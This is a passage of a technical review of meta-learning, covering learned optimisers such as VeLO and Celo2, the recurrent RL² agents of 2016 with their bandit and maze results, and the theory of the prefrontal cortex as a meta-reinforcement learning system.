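Cutting the runs into short segments keeps the gradients small but brings back the bias. When Metz and colleagues meta-learned Adam's learning rate this way, starting near the best value, short segments drove the rate down and raised the outer loss. The sum of the segments' gradients tended to point away from the true gradient.

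Metz and colleagues' solution was to smooth the outer loss by averaging it over small random changes to the optimiser's weights. They estimated the gradient of the smoothed loss both by backpropagation and by evolution strategies, which only compare the losses of randomly changed optimisers, and gave more weight to whichever estimate was less noisy at the time. As meta-training progressed, the noise in the backpropagation estimate could be up to twenty orders of magnitude larger than the noise in the evolution strategies estimate.

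This allowed meta-training on runs of 10,000 steps. The resulting optimiser trained small convolutional networks faster than tuned hand-designed optimisers, in both wall-clock time and number of steps. It was a feedforward network with about 1,000 weights rather than a recurrent network, and its inputs included running averages of past gradients in place of a learned hidden state.

### VeLO and its retest

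In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to get a general-purpose optimiser through scale. For each weight matrix or other block of parameters in the network being trained, an LSTM with 512 units receives summary statistics, the training loss and the fraction of training completed. Its output sets the weights of a tiny feedforward network with four units per hidden layer, which computes the update for each parameter. Schmidhuber's fast-weight design of 1992 similarly used one network to set the weights of another. Because the LSTM runs once per block, the computation it needs depends on the number of blocks instead of the number of parameters.

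The task distribution included image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and other learned optimisers. The outer loop used only evolution strategies to minimise the loss at the end of each full run. This outer loop took about 4,000 TPU-months, where a TPU-month is one month of computation on one of Google's AI chips.

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks similar to those in meta-training. It was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them, and more than four times as fast on about half. On over 85% of the tasks, a single run of VeLO beat the best of 1,000 runs of an Adam variant with different settings. VeLO also learned to increase its step size at the start of training and reduce it towards the end.

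VeLO's developers reported that it fell behind when training models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs close to or above 200,000 steps. It also did poorly on reinforcement learning, which was not among the tasks it was trained on. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimiser.

An independent test was less favourable to VeLO. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared it with five hand-designed optimisers, run with default settings, on four larger workloads from a public benchmark. Their speed score measures how quickly an optimiser reaches a target compared with the fastest one, and an optimiser that is fastest on every workload scores 1.

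| Optimiser | Speed, training target | Speed, validation target |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |

These scores use wall-clock time. VeLO was slow to reach the training targets, although it had been meta-trained to lower the training loss. It did best on the validation targets, which use held-out data. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this is partly because several of the optimisees were overfitting, so an optimiser that fits the training data less well may do better on new data.

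They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. The user has to set the number of training steps in advance, and on two workloads this choice determined whether VeLO reached the training target in time. Four workloads are a small sample, but they were closer to practical use than most of the 83 tasks, and Adam had not been tuned for them. These results make it doubtful that VeLO would ever save as much compute as its training used.

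### Smaller optimisers in 2026

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) went in the opposite direction in *Celo2*. They meta-trained a small feedforward network in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image tasks at 8 × 8 pixels. The network learns only the direction of the update. A fixed rule rescales its output to a standard size, and the user chooses the learning rate and its schedule, so the outer loop no longer has to learn the step size, the part most prone to short-horizon bias.

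Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks it was meta-trained on. Training remained stable, and Celo2 did better than VeLO and AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. A hand-designed component may partly explain this result, because Celo2 processes the updates for each weight matrix with a method borrowed from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser. Moudgil and colleagues describe Celo2 and Muon as competitive with each other. They also have an interest in promoting their own optimiser, although Rezk and colleagues had already found weaknesses in VeLO.

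Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) also addressed long runs in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. If every run starts from random weights, meta-training spends much of its time on early steps that the optimiser already handles well. They therefore saved the optimisee at its lowest loss, just before training stalled or diverged, and started many later runs from there. To keep this stable, the learned optimiser first imitated a hand-designed one and gradually took over.

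With this training, which took less than seven GPU-hours, Celo2 had a lower loss than AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, this version improved on the original Celo2, but Muon, a human-designed optimiser, had the lowest loss.

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) describes an optimiser that stores averages of past gradients over separate periods, with longer periods for older gradients. A small attention network sets how much each average contributes to the next update. Meta-training took less than one GPU-hour, and the optimiser beat Adam on small language, image and graph models. But Adam ran with default settings, and the learned optimiser took 2.3 times as long per step as Adam on the language model GPT-Tiny.

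Learned optimisers have moved away from recurrent networks, as few-shot learning did with matching networks and SNAIL. The 2016 LSTM optimiser had to learn what to remember about past gradients. Celo2 and the optimiser of Choi and colleagues keep averages that people specified in advance, and meta-training determines only how to use them.

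## 2016: RL² and learning from reward in the hidden state

An agent in reinforcement learning chooses an action, receives a reward, and has to find out for itself whether another action would have earned a higher one. It has less to learn from than the LSTM of 2001, which received the correct answer to the previous step, or the learned optimisers, which received gradients. In 2016, two groups independently showed that a recurrent network with fixed weights can learn under these conditions too.

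In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) wanted to make learning from reward faster. The best systems of the time needed tens of thousands of rounds to master an Atari game, or nearly 40 days of continuous play, while a human player had needed two hours. Duan and colleagues blamed the systems' lack of prior knowledge, which forced them to learn about the world from scratch. They proposed training a network on many related tasks so that it would acquire this knowledge. The name RL² refers to the two reinforcement learning algorithms involved, a slow one that sets the network's weights and a fast one that the network's activity carries out.

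*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) started from the 2001 experiments. It replaced the delayed target with the network's previous action and the reward that followed, and kept the rest of the method largely the same.

### One step of RL²

Each task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state and the reward, which depend only on the current state and action. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, but it can attempt the task several times. At each step, RL² computes the following:

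x(t) = (s(t), a(t−1), r(t−1), d(t−1))

h(t) = G(h(t−1), x(t))

π(t) = softmax(V h(t) + c)

The input x(t) contains the current state s, the previous action a, the reward r for that action, and a flag d, which is 1 if an attempt has just ended and 0 otherwise. The update G is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The output π(t) gives a probability for each action, and the agent picks its next action at random according to these probabilities.

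The reward carries less information than the delayed target, which gave the right answer even when the network was wrong. The reward only measures how well the chosen action did, so the network also needs that action as an input. It can't recover the action from its hidden state, because the action is sampled outside the network. The flag is useful because a restart moves the agent to a new state, and the network might otherwise treat that change as an effect of its last action.

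The hidden state carries over from one attempt to the next and resets only when a new task begins. Duan and colleagues also tried resetting part of it at each new attempt, but this did not improve results.

The outer loop adjusts the weights to maximise the expected reward over the whole task episode:

J = E[Σ γ^t r(t)], summed over all steps of all attempts

Duan and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The best possible total for each task doesn't depend on the agent, so maximising total reward is the same as minimising regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best action from the start.

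The objective rewards exploration because it covers all the attempts. Suppose that one action always gives a reward of 0.6, while another gives 1 every time in half of the tasks and nothing in the rest. An agent that acts only once should take the safe action, since the other gives 0.5 on average. If it can act ten times, it does better by testing the uncertain action first. In half of the tasks it then collects 10, and in the others it switches after one failure and collects 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The average is 7.7, against 6 for always taking the safe action. An objective that scored each action only by its own reward would never favour the test. The test also helps only if the hidden state keeps its result.

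The two papers use "trial" and "episode" in opposite senses. Duan and colleagues use "trial" for the whole time spent on one task and "episode" for a single attempt. Wang and colleagues use "episode" for the whole time spent on one task and "trial" for a single round within it, such as one pull of a slot machine's arm.

Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation for the outer loop, which makes rewarding actions more likely but limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues used another standard method, advantage actor-critic, and stressed that the learned procedure can differ greatly from the algorithm that trained it, for example in how fast it learns and how it explores.

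### Bandits with unrelated arms

A multi-armed bandit resembles a row of slot machines. In Duan and colleagues' version, each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise. They drew each probability independently at random between 0 and 1, so pulling one arm gave no information about the others. The agent has to balance trying out the arms against pulling the one that looks best so far.

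The paper compares RL² with several hand-designed methods. The greedy method always pulls the arm with the highest average payout so far. UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms it has rarely pulled, and pulls the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a payout probability for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index method scores each arm by combining its estimated payout with the value of learning more about it, then pulls the arm with the highest score. The table shows each method's total reward, averaged over 1,000 new bandits.

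| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The comparison was demanding for RL². Duan and colleagues tuned the other methods separately for each setting and gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins index the true distribution of the payout probabilities, which RL² had to learn from its training tasks.

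With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² earned 83.5, slightly more than the Gittins index with 82.8. This doesn't contradict the theory because, according to Duan and colleagues, the index is optimal for an endless series of pulls with discounted rewards, and they could compute it only approximately. When the number of pulls is fixed, exploring near the end is wasteful, and an agent trained for exactly that number can learn to stop exploring. Wang and colleagues describe the index as optimal for a fixed number of pulls, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

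RL² did clearly worse than the Gittins policy with 50 arms and 500 pulls, with a total reward of 438.9 against 463.7. The best of 50 such arms gives a reward with a probability of 0.98 on average, so an agent that knew the best arm from the start would get about 490. RL² therefore had a regret of about 51, almost twice the Gittins policy's regret of about 26.

### Imitating the Gittins policy

Either the GRU could not carry out a good strategy for so many arms and pulls, or the outer loop had failed to find the right weights. To find out which, Duan and colleagues used supervised learning to train the same architecture to reproduce the Gittins policy's choices on recorded runs. The trained network did as well as the Gittins policy on new bandits.

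Suitable weights therefore existed, and the gap came from the outer loop. The GRU's 256 hidden units were enough to hold a record of wins and losses for 50 arms, which takes only 100 numbers. Imitation also makes training much easier because it supplies a correct choice for every pull. With reward alone, the benefit of trying many arms early comes hundreds of pulls later and has to be detected in noisy totals.

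The discount factor may have made this harder. At 0.99, a reward 100 pulls later counts for only 37% of its value, and one 300 pulls later counts for 5%. The outer loop therefore gave little weight to the late benefits of early exploration, although the table shows the undiscounted total.

Imitation can't replace the outer loop in general, because it needs a good policy to copy. The bandit result doesn't show that a GRU is sufficient for every task, and Duan and colleagues expected extremely long tasks to require better architectures as well.

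### Random decision problems and mazes

An action in a bandit doesn't affect what the agent can do next. Duan and colleagues therefore also generated random decision problems with ten states and five actions, where each attempt lasted ten steps. The table gives the total reward over all attempts. The best hand-designed method for 10 and 25 attempts adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the best for 50 or more is an optimistic form of Thompson sampling.

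| Attempts | Random | Greedy | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.1 | 134.8 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| 25 | 250.2 | 368.8 | 427.8 | 445.7 |
| 50 | 499.7 | 769.3 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
| 75 | 749.9 | 1172.9 | 1449.2 | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 999.4 | 1578.5 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

RL² was about 4% ahead with 10 or 25 attempts and about 3% behind with 100. Duan and colleagues explain the early lead by the shortage of data. Ten attempts give only 100 steps, far too few to estimate the whole problem. (They count 140 unknown quantities, but ten states and five actions give 50 mean rewards and 450 free transition probabilities.) An agent therefore does better by settling early on actions that seem good, and the outer loop trained RL² for this situation. With more attempts, the outer loop had a harder problem, as in the long bandits.

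In the third test, the agent used first-person images to search a maze of 5 × 5 cells for a target in an unknown place. It received a reward of 1 at the target and lost 0.04 for every step. The maze and the target stayed the same for two attempts of up to 250 steps each. Training used 1,000 mazes, and the test used another 1,000.

The agent took 52.4 steps on average to reach the target on its first attempt and 39.1 on its second. It found the target in more than 99% of cases both times, so failures in difficult mazes don't explain the shorter paths. Duan and colleagues then allowed five attempts, although they had trained the agent on only two. The extra attempts took 43 to 44 steps on average, slightly more than the second but well below the first. In larger mazes of 9 × 9 cells, the average fell from 180.1 steps on the first attempt to 151.8 on the second.

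These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the network's initial weights. Even the best agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

Wang and colleagues pointed to a similar result in navigation experiments by Mirowski and colleagues, who had not described their work as meta-learning. An agent with stacked LSTMs took about 100 steps to find a goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. A feedforward network that saw only the current image did not get faster.

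### Bandits with related arms

Duan and colleagues mostly used tasks with little structure, such as bandit problems in which the arms' payouts were unrelated. Wang and colleagues were more interested in structured tasks, because a learned algorithm can exploit regularities that a general method does not use.

The first experiment gave the agent 100 pulls on a bandit with two independent arms. The agent was an LSTM with 48 units that received its previous action, the resulting reward and the number of the pull. After training on 20,000 bandits, it had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but higher regret than the Gittins policy. When the reward was removed from the input, the agent did no better than chance on any of the bandit tasks, because its hidden state then recorded only its own choices, which contain no information about which arm is better.

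The plotted results average the best five of 100 agents, each with a randomly chosen learning rate and discount factor. Wang and colleagues picked these five by their results on one half of the test bandits and plotted their results on the other half, so the curves don't just reflect lucky test scores. The curves show what a well-tuned agent can achieve, and a typical one may have done considerably worse.

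In the next experiment, the payout probabilities of the two arms added to one. In the medium version, one arm paid with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25. A reward from the first arm raises the probability that it is the better one from 50% to 75%, and a second reward from that arm raises it to 90%. If the arms were unrelated, these rewards would give no information about the second arm.

Agents trained on related arms learned to use the connection between them. They did better on related arms than agents trained on unrelated arms, and about as well as the Gittins policy, which treats the arms as independent. They did worse on unrelated arms because they relied on a connection that wasn't there.

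Agents trained on the medium version also did well outside their training probabilities, when the first arm's probability could be anything between 0 and 1. On a hard version, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, they did as well as agents trained on it. Training on the hard version transferred poorly to the others. Wang and colleagues suggested that this might be because the hard version is difficult to learn.

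### Paying for information

In the related two-armed bandits, an agent can do well by always pulling the arm with the higher estimated payout. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a bandit where an agent can earn more by choosing an arm that is known to be worse. It has eleven arms with fixed payouts and lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays a tenth of the target's number, so a payout of 0.2 means arm 2 is the target. The target changes from task to task, but the eleventh arm always identifies it.

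On the first pull, the informative arm pays 0.55 on average. Any other arm pays (5 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.4 on average, so an agent that considers only the next reward would never choose the informative arm. But after one pull of it, the agent knows the target and can pull it four times:

0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55

The alternative is to try the arms one at a time until the target turns up, then stay with it. The total depends on how long the search takes.

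| Target found on pull | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 9 |
| not found | 0.5 | 5 |

The average is 11.0, just over half of what an agent can earn by using the informative arm. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then the target every time. Thompson sampling searched arm by arm, even though Wang and colleagues gave it the true distribution of tasks, because it only pulls arms that might be the best one and the informative arm never is. UCB did even worse because it tried every arm once, even after finding the target.

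### Bandits that change

In the last bandit experiment, the payout probabilities changed during the 100 pulls, rarely in some episodes and often in others. The agent could tell how often they changed only from its own rewards.

A simple method for changing payouts is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a model of animal learning that updates an estimate v after each reward r:

v := v + α(r − v)

This rule is the running mean with a constant learning rate α in place of 1/t. A higher α makes the estimate follow changes faster but also react more to random variation. The best single value for this mixture of tasks was 0.5, and the trained LSTM had lower regret than the rule with that value. It also did better than UCB and Thompson sampling.

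To see whether the LSTM adjusted its learning rate, Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to the agent's choices in blocks of ten task episodes. The fitted learning rate, α, was higher when the payouts changed often. As a check, they applied the same procedure to choices generated by the rule with a fixed α, and the fitted value stayed constant. The LSTM's weights were fixed, so the adjustment must have taken place in its hidden state. The fit improved when the model also allowed for occasional random choices, which suggested to them that the LSTM's algorithm was not exactly the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

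Wang et al. also trained agents on the two-step task from neuroscience and on Harlow's object-choice task from animal psychology. This work later supported a theory of the prefrontal cortex.

### Recurrent agents against specialised methods

RL² became a standard baseline for meta-reinforcement learning, and it usually performed worse than the methods compared with it. These included task-inference methods, which add a separate training signal for identifying the current task. One of them, variBAD, learns to predict the states and rewards of the task from what the agent has seen so far. RL² has no such signal and learns to store information about the task only because doing so eventually increases its reward.

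Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argued that poor implementations caused many of these losses. Their carefully tuned recurrent agents did at least as well as specialised methods on 18 of 21 simulated tasks with hidden information. Only some of the tasks involved meta-learning, and the results on those were mixed. The recurrent agents beat variBAD when a simulated cheetah had to discover which way to run, but lost to it when the runner was a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid.

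The choice of outer-loop algorithm again made a large difference. In a task with a simulated ant whose velocity was hidden, replacing one standard reinforcement learning algorithm with another raised the reward from 311 to 2,124. The type of recurrent network hardly mattered on most tasks. This fits the imitation result of Duan and colleagues, although the hidden-velocity task isn't meta-learning.

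Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, found this evidence unconvincing. Ni and colleagues had tuned their recurrent agents more than the competing methods, and had tested only one specialised meta-learning method. Beck and colleagues tuned every method equally, trying five learning rates for each. In their tests, the plain recurrent agent, which they treat as equivalent to RL², was a weak baseline on simulated walking and running.

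The recurrent agent performed much better when its recurrent network set the weights of the network that chose the actions. A network that sets another network's weights is called a hypernetwork, and it is a close relative of Schmidhuber's slow network of 1992. With a hypernetwork, the agent clearly beat the task-inference methods on the two tasks where a cheetah or an ant had to discover which direction to go. It was about level with them when the cheetah had to find the right speed, and on a walking robot whose physics varied in 65 parameters.

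The hypernetwork also had the advantage of feeding the current state directly to the network that chose the actions. When Beck and colleagues gave the plain agent this input, it improved but still did worse than the hypernetwork on most tasks. Most results came from only three training runs, so small differences mean little, but this gap was large. It suggests that the architecture can matter as much as the outer loop once tasks become more complex than bandits.

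Robot manipulation has been harder for all these methods. The ML10 and ML45 tests in Meta-World, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, use kinds of task that do not occur in training. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports modest results for both MAML and RL² when trained with the benchmark's newer reward functions, and no statistically significant difference between them. MAML stores what it learns about a task in its weights, using gradient descent, rather than in a hidden state as RL² does, and neither approach had a clear advantage here.

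By then, learning from reward with fixed weights had a new name, "in-context reinforcement learning", which *Reward Is Enough* (2025) credits to Laskin and colleagues in 2023. The same paper traces the study of such algorithms back to the two papers of 2016. In their survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hoppmann and Scholz call RL² the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners. They also complain that researchers rarely define their performance measures mathematically, which makes fair comparisons difficult.

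RL² was still a baseline in October 2026. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) kept its inputs but used a larger recurrent memory, which holds the weights of a small model and updates them as the agent acts. This memory resets at each attempt, and the agent looks up summaries of earlier attempts separately. Najar and colleagues report a success rate of over 50% on the new kinds of task in ML10 and ML45. However, they ran the competing methods with default settings, and Ni and colleagues showed how much recurrent agents can gain from tuning.

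*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of agent that have the same RL² inputs and outer-loop algorithm, so they differ mainly in their memory. They include a GRU and a transformer that keeps its entire history. The paper's new agent keeps up to 32 of the most recent steps in full and compresses everything earlier into a fixed-size summary, which it rewrites every 32 steps. In runs eight times longer than those in training, it was performing better than all the others by the end, and it used about 1% of the memory needed for the full history.

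They also altered the agent's stored summary directly. Clearing the summary removed its benefit. Replacing it with one from another task shifted the agent's behaviour towards that task, although the agent's weights had not changed.

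## 2018 onwards: the prefrontal cortex as a trained recurrent learner

The recurrent agents of 2016 learned from reward at two speeds, slowly through their weights and quickly through their hidden state. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that the brain similarly learns at two speeds. They suggested that the chemical messenger dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions, and that the activity of the trained circuits then carries out a second, faster learning algorithm. Cotter and Conwell had concluded in 1990 that learning behaviour needs no change in synapses, and the 2018 theory added where in the brain such learning might happen and what would train it.

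### Two learning systems in one brain

The standard account of reward learning in neuroscience borrows from reinforcement learning. It interprets short bursts and dips in dopamine as a reward prediction error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r is the reward, V is the future reward the animal expects, and γ is the discount factor. A positive error means the outcome was better than expected. It strengthens the synapses that contributed to the action just taken, mainly in the striatum, a structure below the cortex. This kind of learning is model-free because it assigns values to actions without representing how the world works.

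Recordings from the prefrontal cortex complicated this account. Neural activity there reflects recent actions and rewards and the current value of each option, so the region seemed to run its own reinforcement learning algorithm in its activity. One proposal was that dopamine handles model-free learning while the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning, which uses knowledge of what leads to what. But dopamine signals also reflect that knowledge, which is hard to explain if the dopamine system is purely model-free.

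Wang and colleagues answered with three assumptions, all of which other researchers had made before. The first is that the prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the parts of the striatum and thalamus it connects to, and that this network receives information about recent actions and rewards. The second is that dopamine adjusts the network's connections by model-free learning, and the third is that the animal faces many related tasks. The 2016 agents learned to learn under these same conditions, so dopamine-driven learning would be the outer loop and the prefrontal network's activity the inner loop. The theory also explains the dopamine signals, because the network supplies the value V in the equation, and the prediction error therefore reflects the information about the task held in the network's activity.

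The 2018 paper tested the idea with six simulations. The agents were LSTMs much like those of 2016, and their weights were fixed before each test. The researchers looked for the qualitative effects seen in animals and people, and did not tune the networks to fit the data.

### A change that the animal has to infer

One simulation reproduced a 2010 experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, in which monkeys looked at a target that appeared on the left or the right. The monkeys got juice for targets on only one side, and the rewarded side switched from time to time.

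Suppose a left target gives a reward of 1, a right target gives none, and the two are equally likely. Before the target appears, the expected reward is 0.5, so a left target produces an error of +0.5 and a right target produces −0.5. Now the sides swap, and the monkey finds out when a left target gives no reward. If the next target appears on the right, a learner that updates only what it has tried still values that target at 0, whereas a learner that uses the rule that exactly one side is rewarded values it at 1, which gives an error of +0.5.

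The monkeys' dopamine neurons changed their response to the untried side straight away, as in the second case, and so did the trained network's prediction errors. The network's hidden state fell into separate clusters depending on which side was rewarded, and it moved from one to the other after a swap. Unlike the network's prediction errors, the dopamine response was weaker for an inferred change than for an experienced one.

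### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free from model-based choices. In the version that Wang and colleagues gave their agent in 2016, each round begins with a choice between two actions. Action 1 leads to state A with probability 0.75 and to state B with probability 0.25. Action 2 reverses these probabilities. One state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. The better state is chosen at random for each ten-round episode, but the transition probabilities never change.

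The most informative rounds are those with a rare transition. Suppose the agent takes action 2, lands in state A against the odds, and receives a reward. A model-free learner credits action 2 and repeats it. But if this was the first round, the reward makes it 90% likely that A is the better state, and action 1 leads there more often. The expected reward for action 1 in the next round is

0.9 × (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.66

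and for action 2 it is only 0.34. The agent should therefore switch, even though action 2 has just paid off.

| Last round | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

The agent's choices showed the model-based pattern, although it was trained with a model-free algorithm. As in the bandit tasks, it did no better than chance when it did not receive the reward as an input.

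Wang and colleagues also cautioned that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents the state of the task suitably, as Akam and colleagues had pointed out in 2015. If the hidden state records whether A or B is giving rewards, for example, the agent only needs to learn to take action 1 when A is and action 2 when B is, without predicting where either action leads. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked like this. They thought more varied training could produce something closer to planning, and cited recurrent networks trained on random mazes that had learned to approximate dynamic programming, a standard planning method.

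The 2018 simulation used transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and episodes of 100 rounds. Before each round, the reward probabilities had a 2.5% chance of being redrawn, so the agent had to keep checking which state was better. Its choices resembled those of rats that Miller and colleagues had tested in 2017, including in how they depended on rounds before the most recent one.

Wang and colleagues then compared the network's prediction errors with those of a model-based planner and a model-free algorithm facing the same events. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's errors. The part of the model-free algorithm's errors that did not overlap with the planner's accounted for practically none. In 2011, Daw and colleagues had found signals resembling a planner's prediction errors in scans of the human striatum, but the people they scanned were less consistent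 than the network, which made purely model-based choices.

The 2016 caveat still applies. The reference planner also kept a running estimate of which state was yielding rewards. An agent that combined the same estimate with two habits would make the same choices, so the comparison can't show that the network plans.

### Harlow's task

In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a piece of food. Each monkey chose between the two objects six times. Harlow shuffled their positions between choices but always put the food under the same object. He then replaced both objects with new ones. The monkeys were slow to find the right object at first, but after a few hundred pairs they needed only one trial. If the first object they tried had food under it, they stayed with it, and otherwise they switched to the other. Harlow's work gave rise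 to the phrase "learning to learn".

In the 2016 version, the agent saw a simulated screen of 84 × 84 pixels and could turn its view left or right. It first had to look at a cross in the centre, which earned a reward of 0.2. Two photographs then appeared, and the agent chose one by turning towards it. One photograph always gave a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1. Their positions varied at random over up to ten trials, after which two new photographs replaced them. Training used 1,000 photographs, and the test used 1,000 others.

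Successful agents performed at chance on the first trial and chose correctly from the second trial on, whichever photograph they had tried first. With the best settings, 43% of training runs reached this level for an agent with two stacked LSTMs, compared with 26% for an agent with one. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so the experiment shows that this training can produce one-trial learning, but not that it does so reliably.

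The 2018 simulation returned to Harlow's six trials per pair. Of 50 networks, 14 reached the highest level, and their average learning curves looked much like those of the monkeys. The curves leave out the other 36 networks and the time, typically more than 3,000 episodes, that the successful ones spent learning to see the photographs and keep the screen in view. This choice is reasonable because Wang and colleagues wanted to isolate how the networks acquired the rule, but it means that the curves give little indication of how much experience the networks needed in total.

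They also trained the network on a variant in which the unrewarded photograph was new on every trial, so remembering which photograph to avoid did not help. The network still chose almost perfectly from the second trial. It must therefore have been able to recognise the rewarded photograph even after first choosing the other one.

### Prefrontal activity and changing learning rates

Two simulations concerned activity in the prefrontal cortex itself. The first used a task in which an option becomes more likely to pay the longer the agent ignores it:

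p = 1 − (1 − p₀)^(n+1)

Here p₀ is the base probability of reward, and n is the number of rounds since the agent last chose that option. With p₀ = 0.1, the probability of reward is 0.1 at n = 0 and 0.41 at n = 4. A nearly optimal strategy is to choose each option in proportion to the reward it yields. Monkeys did this in experiments by Lau and Glimcher and by Tsutsui and colleagues, and so did the network, even for base probabilities that were not used in training.

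Tsutsui and colleagues had found prefrontal neurons that encoded the previous choice, its reward, the combination of the two, and the current value of the options. Units in the network encoded the same quantities. This is fairly weak support for the theory, since any system that solves the task has to keep track of past choices and rewards, however it was trained.

The other simulation reproduced a 2007 human experiment by Behrens and colleagues, which resembled the changing bandits of 2016. People adjusted their estimates faster when the payout probabilities changed often, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, tracked how changeable the task was. Like the 2016 agent, the network adjusted its learning rate, and about 37% of its units tracked how changeable the task was. Earlier models had explained such adjustments with purpose-built mechanisms, but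 this network acquired them through general training.

Wang and colleagues point out that the learning rates fitted to the network's choices were orders of magnitude larger than the rate of 0.00005 used to train its weights. But the two aren't directly comparable, because the fitted rates scale changes in a value estimate, while the training rate scales changes in connection strengths.

### Dopamine as an input

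The last simulation gave dopamine a second role, as an input carrying information about recent rewards. The theory requires the network to receive this information but does not specify how, so it could come from the taste of juice or from dopamine. When the researchers fed the network the prediction error in place of the reward, it behaved much as before on the other five tasks.

They then simulated an experiment by Stopper and colleagues, who let rats choose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. Blocking dopamine when a reward arrived made the rats choose that lever less often. Triggering dopamine when the risky lever paid nothing made them choose it more often. In the simulation, the safe option paid 1 and the risky one paid 4 with probability 0.125 or 0.5, so the risky option was worth 0.5 or 2 on average. The simulation imitated blocking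 or triggering dopamine by subtracting from or adding to the prediction error that the network received.

The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats' had. Under the standard account, the rats' preferences changed because altered dopamine had changed their synapses. The network's weights were fixed, so its preferences could change only because the altered signal had put false information about the rewards into its hidden state. The simulation shows that this second explanation is possible, but the rats' behaviour fits both.

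### Blocking plasticity and silencing activity

An experiment can separate the two explanations only if it interferes with synaptic change and with activity independently. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) did this in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice, a part of the prefrontal cortex that encodes value and exchanges signals with dopamine neurons.

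The mice chose between two water spouts by licking. One spout was more likely to receive a new reward (for example, with a probability of 0.6 versus 0.1), and the probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many daily sessions, the mice got better at adjusting their choices to recent rewards. The theory attributes this slow improvement to synaptic change, and the trial-to-trial adjustments to neural activity.

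The researchers used a light-activated protein that blocks an enzyme needed for strengthening synapses but leaves existing connections intact. They switched it on for three seconds after every choice.

| Intervention in the orbitofrontal cortex | Mice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking plasticity during 30 training sessions | 5, plus 5 controls | slower improvement across sessions |
| Blocking plasticity in trained mice | 5 | no detectable effect on choices |
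| Silencing activity in trained mice, in about 13% of trials | 6, plus 5 controls | choices depended much less on past rewards |

When the researchers silenced the region, the mice fell back on a fixed preference for one side. On the following trials, their use of past rewards largely recovered.

Hattori and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same task, with weights that changed only between sessions of 500 trials. In both mice and networks, the way activity encoded value and the way past rewards influenced choices changed together, shifting a lot early in training and then settling. An unclaimed reward stayed at its spout, so some alternation between the spouts earned more rewards, but only the networks learned to alternate.

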